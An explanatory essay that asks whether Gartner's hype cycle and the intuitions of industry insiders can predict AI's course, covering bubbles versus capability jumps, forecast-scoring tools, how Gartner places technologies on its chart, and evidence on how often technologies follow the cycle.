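# Do technology hype cycles and insider intuitions predict the trajectory of AI?

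## What would count as predicting the course of AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work once thought to need a human mind, such as writing, programming or proving theorems. Since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, companies have spent trillions of dollars on AI, and investors, governments and workers want to know how it will develop. Few of them can judge the technology directly, so many rely on either a pattern that past technologies are supposed to follow or the judgment of people who have spent their careers in the industry.

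The best-known pattern is the hype cycle, popularised by the research firm Gartner, in which expectations of a new technology climb to a peak, collapse and then recover to a stable level. A forecaster finds AI's place on this curve and reads off what comes next. Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* puts agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence, at the "Peak of Inflated Expectations", so a fall should follow. Yet in a January press release on AI spending, Gartner (2026) had placed AI as a whole in the "Trough of Disillusionment", the low point of the cycle, for all of 2026. A technology executive at the software company GoodData told Verdict that AI was somewhere between the two. These placements need not contradict each other, since agents are only one branch of AI. But someone using the curve to forecast AI will expect either a bad year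 or an improvement, depending on which placement they have heard.

People who appeal to experience usually cite how many years they have worked or how many crashes they have seen. Jerry Kaplan, who founded an early tablet computer company, told an audience in Silicon Valley that he had lived through four bubbles and that the end of this one would be "really bad", according to BBC's *'It's going to be really bad'*. The investor Bill Gurley gave a similar diagnosis in March 2026. Fortune (2026) quotes him as explaining that some people get rich quickly, and then a crowd arrives that wants to get rich too. The journalist Fred Vogelstein, quoted on ma.tt (2025), says that conversations about AI feel exactly like those about the internet in 1999. Blankenhorn (2023) cited both his 45 years as a business reporter and Gartner's curve as grounds for expecting the AI boom to bust.

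Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has worked on AI for twelve years and makes the opposite forecast. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) argues from scaling laws, the observed pattern that models become more capable with more computing power. If the pattern holds for another year or two, he expects "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He had made much the same forecast, with a horizon of a few years, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *We are near the end of the exponential*.

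Long experience in the industry therefore can't settle the matter by itself, because experienced people seem to disagree. But Gurley is talking about the price of companies and Amodei about what machines will be able to do, so both could turn out to be right.

### Four curves

A forecast about "AI" may concern any of four quantities, each of which can be drawn as a curve over time:

- **Expectations** are what people believe the technology will do. Surveys and press coverage give a rough measure.
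- **Capabilities** are what the systems can do, on tests or in real work.
- **Adoption** is how many people and organisations use them, and how heavily.
- **Asset prices** are what investors pay for shares and other claims on the companies involved.

The internet after 2000 is the standard example of these curves moving apart. Technology shares crashed while the number of people online kept growing. In 金融界's *这正是互联网泡沫破裂的方式！* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, the market analyst Tom Essaye says investors had assumed that more users would quickly mean huge profits, and companies built networks on that assumption. According to an episode of the podcast SuperDataScience, most of the companies that laid fibre-optic cable in the 1990s went bankrupt, but their surplus cable had cut the cost of bandwidth by more than 90% by 2004. A 1999 forecast that "the internet will crash" would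 have been right about share prices but wrong about internet use.

Gartner's own figures for AI show something similar, with spending expected to grow by about half in 2026 while the technology is in the trough of disillusionment. Its analyst John-David Lovelock told CIO Dive (2026) that expectations for AI "won't get lower than they are this year". In the same January forecast, Gartner expected AI spending to rise 44% in 2026, to $2.52 trillion. By September it expected $2.7 trillion, according to *Gartner expects global AI spending to grow by 49.5% in 2026* (Kitson, 2026).

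(Spending is not quite any of the four curves. More than half of Gartner's January total was for infrastructure such as servers, much of which technology companies buy because they expect customers later. It is partly adoption and partly a bet on adoption.)

Direct measures of adoption look more modest. In Gartner's survey of technology executives, 17% of organisations had deployed AI agents, and more than 60% expected to do so within two years. A separate Gartner survey found that 22% had scaled AI across several business units or taken an "AI-first approach". Lovelock drew no conclusion about the fourth curve, telling CIO Dive that he could see no problem with the revenue flowing into AI but couldn't say whether there was one in the stock market.

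The hype cycle, taken literally, describes only expectations. Predicting from "AI is in the trough" that "AI shares will fall" or "the models will stop improving" requires a further assumption about how expectations affect share prices or technical progress, and that assumption needs its own evidence.

### Bubble and discontinuity

The two claims that dominate arguments about AI are that it is a bubble and that it marks a break with past progress. People often treat these as competing views.

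The first is about asset prices. *Bubbles and Crashes*, Goldfarb and Kirsch's history of technology investment, defines a boom and bust as a rise in prices followed by a sharp fall, whatever the cause. A bubble is a boom in which investors pay more than reasonable expectations of future profit would justify. Shares in RCA, the leading American radio manufacturer, cost $43 in January 1926, $568 at their peak in September 1929 and $15 in 1932. That was a boom and bust, but whether it was also a bubble depends on what a sensible buyer could have believed in 1929, because a foolish purchase and a reasonable bet that went wrong look the same in the price record.

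The distinction is hard to apply even with a century of hindsight. In 1879 the Bell telephone company struggled to sell shares at $50. Within months it had settled a dispute with its most dangerous competitor, and the last shares of the same issue sold for $600. Goldfarb and Kirsch can't say for certain whether that was a bubble, because too little evidence about the buyers survives. The finance professor Anat Admati told the BBC that nobody can be certain of a bubble until it has burst, but on this definition even a crash doesn't settle whether there was one.

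A discontinuity is a claim about capabilities: a jump in some measured ability well above what its earlier trend predicted. Suppose scores on a test have risen by about 10 points a year for five years. A gain of 12 points next year is ordinary variation, and a gain of 40 would be a discontinuity. The trend may itself be very steep. An ability that has doubled every year for a decade and doubles again has shown no discontinuity, however startling the result. (How large a jump should count is a matter of choice, and a fair test makes that choice before the new score arrives.)

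Since one claim concerns prices and the other a measured ability, all four combinations are possible:

| | Capability jumps well above its earlier trend | Capability stays near its earlier trend |
|---|---|---|
| **Investors pay more than reasonable profit expectations justify** | Both: the systems leap ahead, but competition passes the gains to users and shareholders lose | Bubble only: progress continues at its usual pace, and prices assumed far more profit than it could bring |
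| **Prices match reasonable profit expectations** | Discontinuity only: the systems leap ahead, and profits are large enough to justify what investors paid | Neither: progress is steady and investors have valued it sensibly |

A crash can still happen in the bottom row, because reasonable bets sometimes fail.

Public figures hold positions in or near most parts of this table. McNamee (2026), a former investor in Google and Facebook, belongs under "bubble only". In *AI's 'existential risks' are all hype*, he sees a dangerous financial bubble and thinks the current technology falls far short of its promise. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, leans towards "both". In August 2025 he said that investors were overexcited about AI, and he also called AI the most important thing to happen in a very long time, according to Nolan (2025), in *Wall Street isn't worried about an AI bubble. Sam Altman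 is*. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, told an interviewer that AI would transform the economy and that a lot of people would lose a lot of money (Fortune, 2025). Andy Jassy of Amazon, quoted in Kiplinger's *What Tech Leaders Have Said About an AI Bubble*, expects AI to reinvent every customer experience and denies that there is a bubble, "at least for Amazon". The investment manager Richard Saperstein, whom Nolan also quotes, recommends large technology companies for their earnings growth and cash flow, an argument that does not depend on a leap in capability.

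None of these people strictly asserts a discontinuity, though. They say that AI is important or will transform the economy, which it could do while improving smoothly. Amodei's argument in his June essay even depends on the old trend continuing. He came closer to claiming a break in September, when he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer. Even that becomes a claim of discontinuity only when someone compares the new pace with the old one.

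### Whose judgement?

Here, an insider is someone who builds, funds, sells or researches the technology. An outsider forecasts it without working in it. Outsiders include members of the public and generalist forecasters, some of whom, usually called superforecasters, have proven records of accuracy in forecasting tournaments.

By this definition, several people who appeal to long experience are outsiders. Blankenhorn, for example, spent his 45 years reporting on business. Outsiders use the pattern shortcut too. Mike Lenox, a business professor at the University of Virginia, told UVA Darden that an AI bubble was already forming and that this was a normal phase of technological disruption. His view draws on the history of other industries and requires no special access to the AI industry.

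"Insiders" is also too broad a group to grade as one, because its members have different knowledge and incentives. Executives see unreleased products, customer contracts and their own spending plans. They also have shares to sell and competitors to outbid, so they don't always have an incentive to be optimistic about other companies. In a remark that Kiplinger collected, Altman said in September 2026 that he was worried about the world's plans for building computing capacity but not about OpenAI's. He may be right about the market, but a company would also benefit if its rivals' lenders believed this.

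Researchers know how the systems work and which problems have recently been solved. This should help them predict next year's capabilities, but it is much less obvious why it should help them predict share prices or how quickly hospitals will buy software. Industry veterans have watched customers and investors behave badly before, which should help more with predicting markets and adoption. But even someone who has seen four bubbles has only a small sample to draw on, and may know little about current models.

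The groups overlap. Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist who has warned about the limits of language models since 2019 and about a possible bubble since 2023 (Fortune, 2025), but he also founded an AI company and sold it to Uber. It makes sense to score his two warnings separately, since he could be right about one and wrong about the other.

### Keeping score

A forecast can be scored only if it can turn out to be wrong. "AI is a bubble" can't be scored because it has no date or threshold. "An index of AI shares will fall by half before the end of 2028, with probability 30%" has both, and it specifies which curve it predicts. Most scoring of such forecasts uses four tools. The numbers below are invented.

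A **base rate** is how often an outcome occurred among comparable past cases. Suppose 20 earlier technologies aroused as much excitement as AI, and share prices later fell by half in 8 of them. The base rate is 8/20, or 40%. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which cases are comparable. If the public could buy shares in only 12 of the 20, and all 8 crashes were among those, the rate for technologies with a public market is 8/12, or 67%. Both figures are correct, but the second looks more relevant to AI, because AI's suppliers include some of the largest listed companies in the world.

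**Calibration** is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten events a 70% chance. The forecaster is well calibrated if about seven happen and overconfident if only four do. A single event can't show calibration, so one famous correct call is weak evidence that the person who made it forecasts well.

The **Brier score** grades individual forecasts. It is the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

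Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose a veteran forecaster says every January that a crash is 90% likely that year, and the crash comes in the fifth year. Newspapers will interview the veteran, whose forecasts score 0.81 in each of the first four years and 0.01 in the fifth. That averages 0.65, which is worse than always saying 50%. A colleague who said 20% every year scores 0.04 four times and then 0.64, an average of 0.16.

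Blankenhorn's predictions resemble this example. He writes that he spent three years predicting the dot-com bust before it happened, and that he can't tell when the AI bust will come. Without dates and probabilities, nobody can score his predictions.

The colleague only repeated a base rate of one crash in five years, or 20% a year, and showed no insight into any particular year. A hype curve or a veteran's intuition is useful for prediction only if forecasts that use it are more accurate than forecasts that use the base rate alone.

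How much a sign helps predict whether a claim is true depends on its **likelihood ratio**, which is how often the sign appears when the claim is true divided by how often it appears when the claim is false. Suppose that 10 of 40 new technologies succeeded, and that great public excitement came before 8 of the 10 successes and 24 of the 30 failures. Excitement came before 80% of each group, so its likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.8 = 1. Of the 32 technologies that aroused excitement, 8 succeeded, or 25%. That is also the success rate among all 40, so in this example excitement doesn't help predict which technologies succeed.

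If excitement had come before only 6 of the 30 failures, the ratio would be 0.8/0.2 = 4. Then 8 of the 14 exciting technologies (57%) would have succeeded, and excitement would be a useful predictor. The two versions differ only in how many failures excitement preceded, and people tend to forget failures.

A veteran's sense of having seen it all before can be tested the same way. Lashinsky (2014), in *Yes, we're in a tech bubble. Here's how I know it*, listed signs he remembered from the dot-com years: a company offering a journalist shares before its stock market debut, a glut of jobs in technology reporting, and too many dinner invitations. He fully expected the bubble to burst but had no idea when. His memory may well have been accurate, but no crash like that of 2000 came in the next five years, so the same signs had now appeared once before a crash and once without one.

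## What is the hype cycle and how are technologies placed on it?

Jackie Fenn drew the hype cycle in 1995, during her first year as an analyst at Gartner, which sells advice by subscription. She wanted to warn companies against buying new technologies too early. Gartner published the chart as a one-off research note. Clients then asked Fenn at conferences when she would update it, according to *After Hype* (Pollock and Williams, 2026), which draws on interviews with Fenn and other analysts who worked on the chart. There are now more than 100 versions, covering nearly 2,000 technologies.

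Part of the idea appeared earlier in *The Sociology of Technology Adoption* (Fosdick, 1992), an article for managers of corporate computing departments. On one graph, Fosdick drew a curve for how useful a technology was to such departments and another for its publicity, which he proposed to measure by counting things like trade press articles and conferences. Publicity peaked first. The database DB2, for example, got most of its attention between 1983 and 1985 but became usable only in 1987, and by the time 6,000 computing departments relied on it, conference speakers had moved on to other topics. Fosdick admitted that he couldn't verify the graph with numbers.

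He blamed the mismatch on incentives. The press needs headlines, vendors need fashionable words for their advertisements, and industry analysts like him earn more from a flashy talk about trends than from a solid talk about a mature product. He didn't much trust technologists either, since an expert in one narrow area may be a poor judge of where the industry is going.

Fosdick says that Gartner adopted his curve, often without crediting him. Gartner's guide to the chart, *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* by Linden and Fenn (2003), does credit him and "others" with noticing that hype precedes maturity. Fenn told Pollock and Williams that John Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress* inspired the names of the stages.

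People often quote Amara's law in support of the chart. Roy Amara, who ran the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation, said that we overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* (2026) dates the remark to 1978, though Ridley, in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, writes that nobody is sure when Amara first said it. The computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider published a similar maxim in 1965, that people overestimate what can be done in one year and underestimate what can be done in five or ten.

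Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026) attributes the two errors to different causes. Forecasters expect too much in the short run because they overlook dull obstacles such as purchasing rules, staff training and old equipment, and too little in the long run because they overlook how small changes add up. The MP3 format made it easy to send music over the internet in the 1990s, but the licences and payment systems it needed did not exist, and record companies' revenues fell. Two decades later, streaming had reorganised the industry.

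Amara's law is a weaker claim than the hype cycle because it doesn't imply a trough. Forecasts could start too high and end too low without anyone losing interest in the technology. The law does imply that the long-run effect exceeds what people expected, whereas the hype cycle implies only that expectations recover to some stable level.

### The five stages

Linden and Fenn describe what a company should expect to see at each stage. The adoption figures are shares of the technology's target audience.

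| Stage | What typically happens | Adoption |
|---|---|---|
| **Innovation Trigger** (originally "Technology Trigger") | A breakthrough, demonstration or press release attracts attention, but only prototypes exist | None |
| **Peak of Inflated Expectations** | Start-ups crowd in, early products are expensive and awkward, and their faults start to attract bad press | Almost none |
| **Trough of Disillusionment** | Early trials fail in public, the media lose interest, and suppliers merge or close while others improve their products | Under 5% |
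| **Slope of Enlightenment** | Better products arrive and more companies learn where the technology works | From under 5% towards 30% |
| **Plateau of Productivity** | Mainstream companies buy it and its benefits are widely accepted | From about 30% |

On this account, almost all of the rise and fall in expectations happens before most intended customers have bought the technology. Linden and Fenn say, however, that adoption of instant messaging took off before or during its peak of hype, and Gartner's 17% adoption figure for AI agents is also high for a technology at the peak.

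The stages have no fixed length. A "normal" technology passes through them in five to eight years, a "fast-track" technology in two to four, and a "long-fuse" technology in a decade or two. Predicting when a technology at its peak will reach the trough therefore requires knowing how fast it is moving through the stages.

Linden and Fenn also allow for technologies that don't complete the cycle or don't follow its stages in order. Fast-track technologies can skip the peak and trough. "Phoenix" technologies, among which they listed AI in 2003, move repeatedly between enthusiasm and disillusionment. "Ghosts" work but find too few buyers, and others become extinct when a competitor overtakes them. These exceptions reasonably describe what happens to products, but they make the pattern hard to refute, because nearly any history fits the chart if a technology may skip the trough, repeat it or die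 in it.

### Two curves in one line

The hype cycle's line combines two curves. The first is a bell curve of excitement, which rises and falls as people talk about the technology and produces the line's peak. The second is an S-curve of maturity, which produces the recovery. Along it, performance improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limits. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025) reproduces a version of this diagram that the researchers Steinert and Leifer drew in 2010.

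In simple notation, if *B*(*t*) is excitement at time *t* and *S*(*t*) is maturity, the height of the line is something like

*y*(*t*) = *a* · *B*(*t*) + *b* · *S*(*t*)

where *a* and *b* are the weights given to each. The shape depends on those weights. With a large enough *b*, the improvement in performance outweighs the loss of excitement and the line never dips at all. To choose the weights, Gartner would have to decide how many points of performance are worth one point of excitement, and it can't do that without units.

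Linden and Fenn say that the vertical axis has a different scale for each technology, so readers can't compare two dots on the same chart by height. For example, a niche networking technology at its peak may get less attention than video on demand gets elsewhere on the curve. Gartner first labelled the axis "visibility" and changed this to "expectations" in 2009. Its explanation, reproduced in CIO Wiki's *Gartner's Hype Cycle Methodology*, is that a technology in the trough may still be very visible through bad press.

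Fosdick's graph avoided this problem by plotting publicity and usefulness as separate curves. A widely discussed technology that nobody could use would have had a high publicity curve and a flat usefulness curve. Gerard, a system administrator who writes critically about cryptocurrency, complains that Gartner's version omits the usefulness curve. He thinks promoters of blockchain (the shared ledger technology behind Bitcoin) like the chart so much because this omission lets them present a failure as the stage before success.

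### How analysts place a dot

Gartner marks each technology as a dot on the chart but has no formula for placing it. Pollock and Williams's interviews show roughly how the analysts decide where it goes.

1. **A specialist takes charge of the dot.** Three or four analysts may sign a chart, but nearly every dot on it can have a separate owner who follows that technology.
2. **The owner collects evidence.** Vendors brief the analysts on their products, and clients tell them what they are buying and what has gone wrong. Analysts also use financial forecasts, estimates of market penetration, press coverage and Google Trends, which shows how often people search for a term.
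3. **The owner proposes a position.** Linden and Fenn say that early in the cycle this depends mostly on how much hype there is, because little else is known. Later it depends more on performance and adoption.
4. **Colleagues argue about it.** One analyst estimated that a chart results from 50 or 60 people "debating and infighting", and said that on some charts 400 play a part. The owner has to defend the position with evidence, which may be hard to find.
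5. **They settle on a position.** One analyst called the final decision a "judgment call".

Analysts probably catch some mistakes by arguing over placements. But two groups negotiating from the same evidence may reach different answers, which wouldn't happen with a formula. *Quantifying the Hype Cycle* (Choi and Geum, 2025) similarly criticizes the chart for relying on expert opinion and having no quantitative foundation.

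The same technology can also be at different positions for different uses. In 2003, Linden and Fenn thought speech recognition might be on the slope in call centres and in the trough on desktop computers. So placing AI on the hype cycle requires specifying which AI and which use.

Analysts told Pollock and Williams about the mistakes they make in placing technologies on the hype cycle. One said it was human nature to think the technologies you study are more advanced than they are, and so to move their dots too quickly. The same analyst said that less experienced colleagues feel they must move the dots every year, sometimes without real evidence that more people are using the technology. An analyst recalled clients who bought a technology early because its dot was moving, then couldn't deploy it when progress stalled.

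Analysts have also been too slow. One remembered initially dismissing the smartphone and leaving it off the chart, a mistake trainers now tell new recruits to remember. According to Gerard, the smartphone appeared on the slope in 2006 without ever having appeared at the peak.

Two of Gartner's practices matter when using old charts as evidence. Analysts told Pollock and Williams that they never move a technology's dot backwards, because that would mean admitting a mistake. If a dot is too far along, they leave it there and wait for the market to catch up. However, two AI technologies that had advanced in 2023 moved back in 2024. One analyst also said that a technology can stay on a chart for at most three years before Gartner removes it to make room for others.

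The first habit makes technologies look as if they follow the curve. If a technology reached the trough, improved for a year and then got worse, its dot would move forward and stop, and the old charts would not show the decline. The second habit hides what happened to a technology, because its dot may vanish either when it has failed or when it has been on the chart long enough. A researcher testing the hype cycle therefore needs some record other than Gartner's dots.

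### How a dot can move money

One of Pollock and Williams's interviewees had worked with large American banks that based part of their innovation budgets on Gartner's hype cycle chart. Another said that vendors sometimes speed up one product or cut back another to suit the chart. When Gartner dropped "Big Data" from a chart, people in that industry were "mortified", and commentators wondered whether the technology had stalled.

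So a placement could be partly self-fulfilling. If analysts move a technology from the trough to the slope, cautious companies may take this as a sign that it is ready and buy it. Suppliers could then use the revenue to fix faults, and adoption would rise, making the analysts' prediction look correct. Buyers might instead wait if the technology stays in the trough, in which case suppliers could run out of money before they improve it.

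Nobody knows how large this effect is. The evidence comes mainly from analysts, who have reason to think their work matters, and Pollock and Williams say they had limited contact with the companies that use the charts. The effect seems likely to be strongest in small markets for business software, where a few dozen large customers can keep a supplier in business. A consumer product that millions of people like would probably survive a poor position on a chart.

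### Why would expectations rise and crash?

*Sora is Incredible and Scary* (2024) summarises a psychological explanation that Fenn and her Gartner colleague Mark Raskino proposed in their 2008 book on the hype cycle. People like novelty and enjoy sharing it, they catch enthusiasm from one another, and they use mental shortcuts to make decisions. This explains the rise fairly well, but it is less clear why the same people would all lose interest at about the same time.

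Hashemi, Gallay and Hongler (2019), in *Opinion formation dynamics*, suggest that delayed information causes the crash. They model public opinion as a pool of favourable judgements about a new technology. The number of judgements in the pool, *N*(*t*), represents the level of expectations. New judgements arrive at λ a month. Experts remove judgements, oldest first, and can examine μ a month, where μ is greater than λ.

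If a judgement has been in the pool for less than *T* months, nobody has had time to discover the technology's flaws, so the judgement is still enthusiastic and the expert puts it back as if it were new. After *T* months, people have found the flaws and the judgement has become sceptical, so the expert discards it.

With invented values of λ = 10, μ = 40 and *T* = 6, the pool at first grows by 10 a month because the experts put every judgement back. In month 24 it holds 240, so a judgement that joins then will wait 240/40 = 6 months, which is long enough to turn sceptical. Until the experts reach it in month 30, they are still reading older, enthusiastic judgements, so the pool keeps growing to 300.

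From month 30 the experts discard 40 judgements a month while only 10 arrive, so the pool shrinks by 30 a month. The delay makes the fall overshoot too. Once the pool is back below 240, new judgements no longer wait long enough to turn sceptical, but the experts still have six months of sceptical judgements to clear. After building for 30 months, expectations collapse in 8, and the pool reaches its lowest point, 60, in month 38.

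In general the drop from peak to trough is μ*T*, here 240, and it takes μ*T*/(μ − λ) months. The longer it takes for flaws to come to light, the bigger the crash. (The paper also prints a formula for the length of a full cycle. One of its denominators has μ where these rules give λ, which looks like a misprint. The rules give μ*T*/λ + μ*T*/(μ − λ), or 32 months in this example.)

The model shows how a steady flow of news can produce a sudden collapse without a scandal or recession. But it doesn't show that new technologies must disappoint, because Hashemi and colleagues assume this by letting judgements turn from enthusiastic to sceptical but not from sceptical to enthusiastic. In the model, an excellent technology would therefore crash just like a useless one. They also don't fit the model to the history of any real technology.

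They do ask how soon an investor could detect that the peak has passed. An alarm that reacts to small changes will often give false warnings, and one that waits for a clear change will be late. The investor in their model faces this tradeoff even with exact knowledge of how the process works, which real investors don't have.

### Can expectations recover without a better technology?

Hashemi and colleagues use their model to explain only the rise and the crash, and attribute the recovery to the S-curve of performance. But if the model keeps running, the pool starts to refill after month 38 and returns to 300 by month 62. They stop after one cycle, though they note that the queue they borrowed repeats forever. Someone who watched only the pool would see expectations climb, collapse and recover, and might conclude that the technology had matured, even though only people's opinions had changed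 in the model.

In other models, the recovery comes from real improvement in the technology. In *Modeling Hype*, expectations depend on how well the technology seems to perform, the media amplify them, and adoption funds further development. In preliminary simulations, expectations overshoot, adoption slows after the disappointment, then picks up again as the technology improves. In *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026), cycles arise from supply, demand and investment, which start to swing when too much money goes into one technology. An AI winter is a period when funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply.

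Different processes can produce similar curves, so the curve alone doesn't show which one is at work. Renewed excitement after a slump might mean that the products have improved, or only that people have forgotten why they were disappointed. Telling these apart requires measuring performance or use directly, as Fosdick wanted to do. He advised managers to ask a vendor for customers who had used the product, and to call them.

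### A guide for buyers or a law?

Gartner usually defends the chart as a guide for companies deciding when to adopt a technology. Fenn told Pollock and Williams that it began as an "adopter beware" message, and she rejects the idea that it is a prophecy. Linden and Fenn advise companies not to buy a technology because it is fashionable or ignore it because it has gone out of fashion. An aggressive company might buy before the trough if the technology is important to its strategy, while a conservative one should usually wait. They recommend other tools for ranking technologies against each other.

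But Gartner has also made stronger claims. The same guide calls the pattern of excitement and disillusionment "inevitable" and says most technologies conform to it because human nature doesn't change. In the text on CIO Wiki, Gartner says its 1999 chart for online business "accurately predicted" the dot-com bust, and Fenn described this prediction as a validation of the tool. One success among so many charts is weak evidence. By 2018, according to Gerard, the guide had a category for innovations that would become obsolete before reaching the plateau.

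The defence works for the advice, because competitors' excitement alone is a poor reason for a company to buy something, whether or not most technologies recover from their troughs. It doesn't work for someone who buys shares in a struggling industry because the slope of enlightenment comes next, since that person needs to know how often technologies in the trough have recovered.

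## Do most technologies follow the hype cycle?

Most technologies probably don't. In *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, The Economist (2024) estimated that "perhaps a fifth" of breakthrough technologies go from innovation to excitement to disappointment to widespread adoption. Of the technologies that fall into the trough of disillusionment, it estimated that six in ten do not rise again. Someone who buys shares in a struggling industry because the slope of enlightenment comes next is therefore counting on something that happens about four times in ten. (Even then, a technology can recover without its early shareholders getting their money back.)

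These figures are rough. The Economist traced technologies through Gartner's old charts and did some analysis of its own, but the article gives no sample size and no rule for deciding when a technology has recovered. If the sample was 50 technologies and ten completed the cycle, the true rate could plausibly be from 11% to 33%. With 200 technologies, the range would narrow to about 15% to 26%. Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told the magazine that it is hard to say much definitively about "vibe-based data".

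The Economist was extending *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), a review by Michael Mullany, an investor who had spent twenty years bringing software to market at companies such as Netscape and VMware. He wrote it after looking for a retrospective of Gartner's charts and finding nothing useful. He started with the first chart, published in 1995, and traced what became of the technologies on it and on later charts. Object-oriented programming, a way of organising software, had become so common that nobody remarked on it. Emergent computing had disappeared from public view. Speech recognition had succeeded, but decades later than its position on the chart implied.

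Mullany found that few technologies had gone through a recognisable hype cycle. Gerard quotes him as saying he has come to believe that the median technology doesn't follow it. His firm, Icon Ventures, said Gartner's predictions had held up "not that well." The Economist reached similar conclusions, but it built on his work and used the same charts, so it provides weaker confirmation than a separate sample would have.

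### How many technologies enter the trough?

Combining The Economist's two estimates gives a rough answer. Suppose they describe the same 100 technologies, and that every technology that climbs out of the trough goes on to widespread adoption. Then the 20 technologies that complete the cycle are the 40% that recover from the trough, so the number that enter the trough is

20 / 0.4 = 50

Of those 50 technologies, 20 recover and 30 don't. The other 50 never enter the trough.

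The number of technologies that enter the trough depends heavily on the estimate that perhaps a fifth complete the cycle. It is about 38 if 15% complete the cycle and about 63 if 25% do. It is also higher if some technologies climb out of the trough but never become widely used.

The Economist says that many technologies become widely used without a slump, but it doesn't say how many. Some of the 50 that avoid the trough must be among these, and the others presumably never amounted to much. Whether a trough is good or bad news depends on how many of the 50 succeeded. The table shows three possible splits, with invented numbers. The last column gives the likelihood ratio of a trough as evidence of success.

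| Successes among the 50 that avoid the trough | Success rate without a trough | Success rate after a trough | Likelihood ratio of a trough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 40% | 2.0 |
| 20 | 40% | 40% | 1.0 |
| 40 | 80% | 40% | 0.44 |

A trough is an encouraging sign if only 5 of the 50 succeed, but a warning if 40 do. The first case may arise because a technology needs some merit to excite many people and then disappoint them. The Economist's estimates are compatible with every row.

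The claim that a technology is overhyped is even harder to draw conclusions from, because people usually make it before any trough, while expectations are still high. Computing a likelihood ratio for it requires knowing what share of eventual successes were overhyped and what share of eventual failures were. The Economist's figures give neither share. They don't show how many technologies caused great excitement and never disappointed anyone, and they probably include few that failed before anyone got excited, since a technology needs some attention to appear on a Gartner chart.

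Research on hype also risks circular reasoning. People often call a technology overhyped because it failed. If a researcher uses those judgements, overhyped technologies will fail more often by definition. A fair test would use judgements people wrote down before they knew the outcome.

### Recoveries, steady rises and flops

The Economist gives railways and the internet as examples of the full cycle. Victorian investors put money into railway shares, which then crashed, but the railway companies used the capital they had raised to build their lines anyway. In the 1990s, futurologists predicted that everyone would do all their shopping online within a couple of years. After the crash of 2000, 135 large internet companies failed, but the cables laid during the boom stayed in use.

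Its examples of steady rises are cloud computing (renting computing power over the internet), social media and, so far, solar power. Home 3D printers, carbon nanotubes (tiny, very strong tubes of carbon) and Web3 (a proposal to rebuild online services on blockchains) boomed and haven't meaningfully recovered since.

But how a technology is classified depends on what is measured. The Economist calls social media a steady rise because the number of users kept growing, even though Myspace collapsed and people doubted that such sites would ever make money. The number of internet users also kept growing after 2000, so by the same measure the internet would be a steady rise too. The Economist's classification of the internet as a full cycle rests only on what happened to share prices and expectations.

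Cloud computing is also hard to classify. The Economist says it had "no euphoria and no bust", but Gartner put it at the Peak of Inflated Expectations in 2009, along with e-books and internet television, according to Comms Business' *Gartner's 2009 Hype Cycle evaluates maturity of 1,650 technologies* (2009). Perhaps Gartner's analysts saw excitement among corporate buyers that never showed up in adoption, or perhaps one of the two is wrong. If such a famous and recent technology is this hard to classify, the estimate of "perhaps a fifth" might change quite a lot if someone else did the counting.

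The flops may not be permanent either. A commenter in *Technology adoption swerve* (2017), a discussion of Mullany's review on the forum MetaFilter, pointed out that electric cars looked like the obvious way forward in the early 1900s. Anyone counting in 1960 would have listed them as a technology that boomed and never came back. Technologies that entered the trough recently have had less time to recover, so the share that eventually recovers could be higher than four in ten, though a recovery that takes a century is too late for investors.

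Mullany found that most of the important technologies adopted since 2000 never appeared on the charts early enough to follow any path. Gerard notes, for example, that the smartphone was already on the slope when it showed up in 2006. Another commenter on MetaFilter suggested that JavaScript, the programming language that makes web pages interactive, spread almost everywhere with little hype. If many successes are like this, public excitement is less necessary for success than the hype cycle implies.

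### What closer studies have found

Academic researchers have mostly studied a few technologies in detail. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, examined Gartner's charts for energy companies and utilities from 2003 to 2009, which covered 46 technologies. They tested three of these more closely: tidal power, photovoltaics (solar panels), and coal gasification plants, which turn coal into gas before burning it. For each one, they compared Gartner's treatment with the number of news articles and internet searches about the technology. Based on this comparison, they strongly criticised Gartner's method and recommended that Gartner base it on a mathematical model.

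Dedehayir and Steinert published a further critique in 2016, which is not fully independent of the first because Steinert worked on both. According to Shi and Herniman's *The role of expectation in innovation evolution* (2023), Dedehayir and Steinert would rather look for bursts of hype within the existing S-curve models than treat the hype cycle as a separate model.

A mismatch between Gartner's charts and the news could have several explanations. Expectations for tidal power might not have followed the curve, or they might have followed it while Gartner put tidal power at the wrong point. News and search counts could also be poor measures of expectations. Steinert and Leifer's criticism therefore casts more doubt on Gartner's method than on the idea that expectations rise, fall and recover.

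The shape of the hype also differs between technologies. *Comparing technological hype cycles* (van Lente, Spitters and Peine, 2013) examined internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, and concluded that hype patterns "vary a lot". How well a field copes with disappointment depends partly on how expectations at different levels affect each other. For example, people might lose faith in one product but still believe in the wider field. The study only covered technologies that had been hyped, so it can't show how often new technologies are hyped.

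A 2012 study of Dutch biofuels by Alkemade and Suurs, which Shi and Herniman describe, may be the most direct measurement of expectations. Alkemade and Suurs collected several thousand public statements and other events from 2000 to 2008 that expressed expectations about biofuels, such as promises, targets and doubts. They found signs of hype-cycle dynamics in all three biofuel technologies they studied. This is evidence for the pattern that doesn't depend on Gartner's dots. But the three biofuels are closer to one case than to three independent ones, because they share many of the same companies, subsidies and newspapers in one small country over the same nine years.

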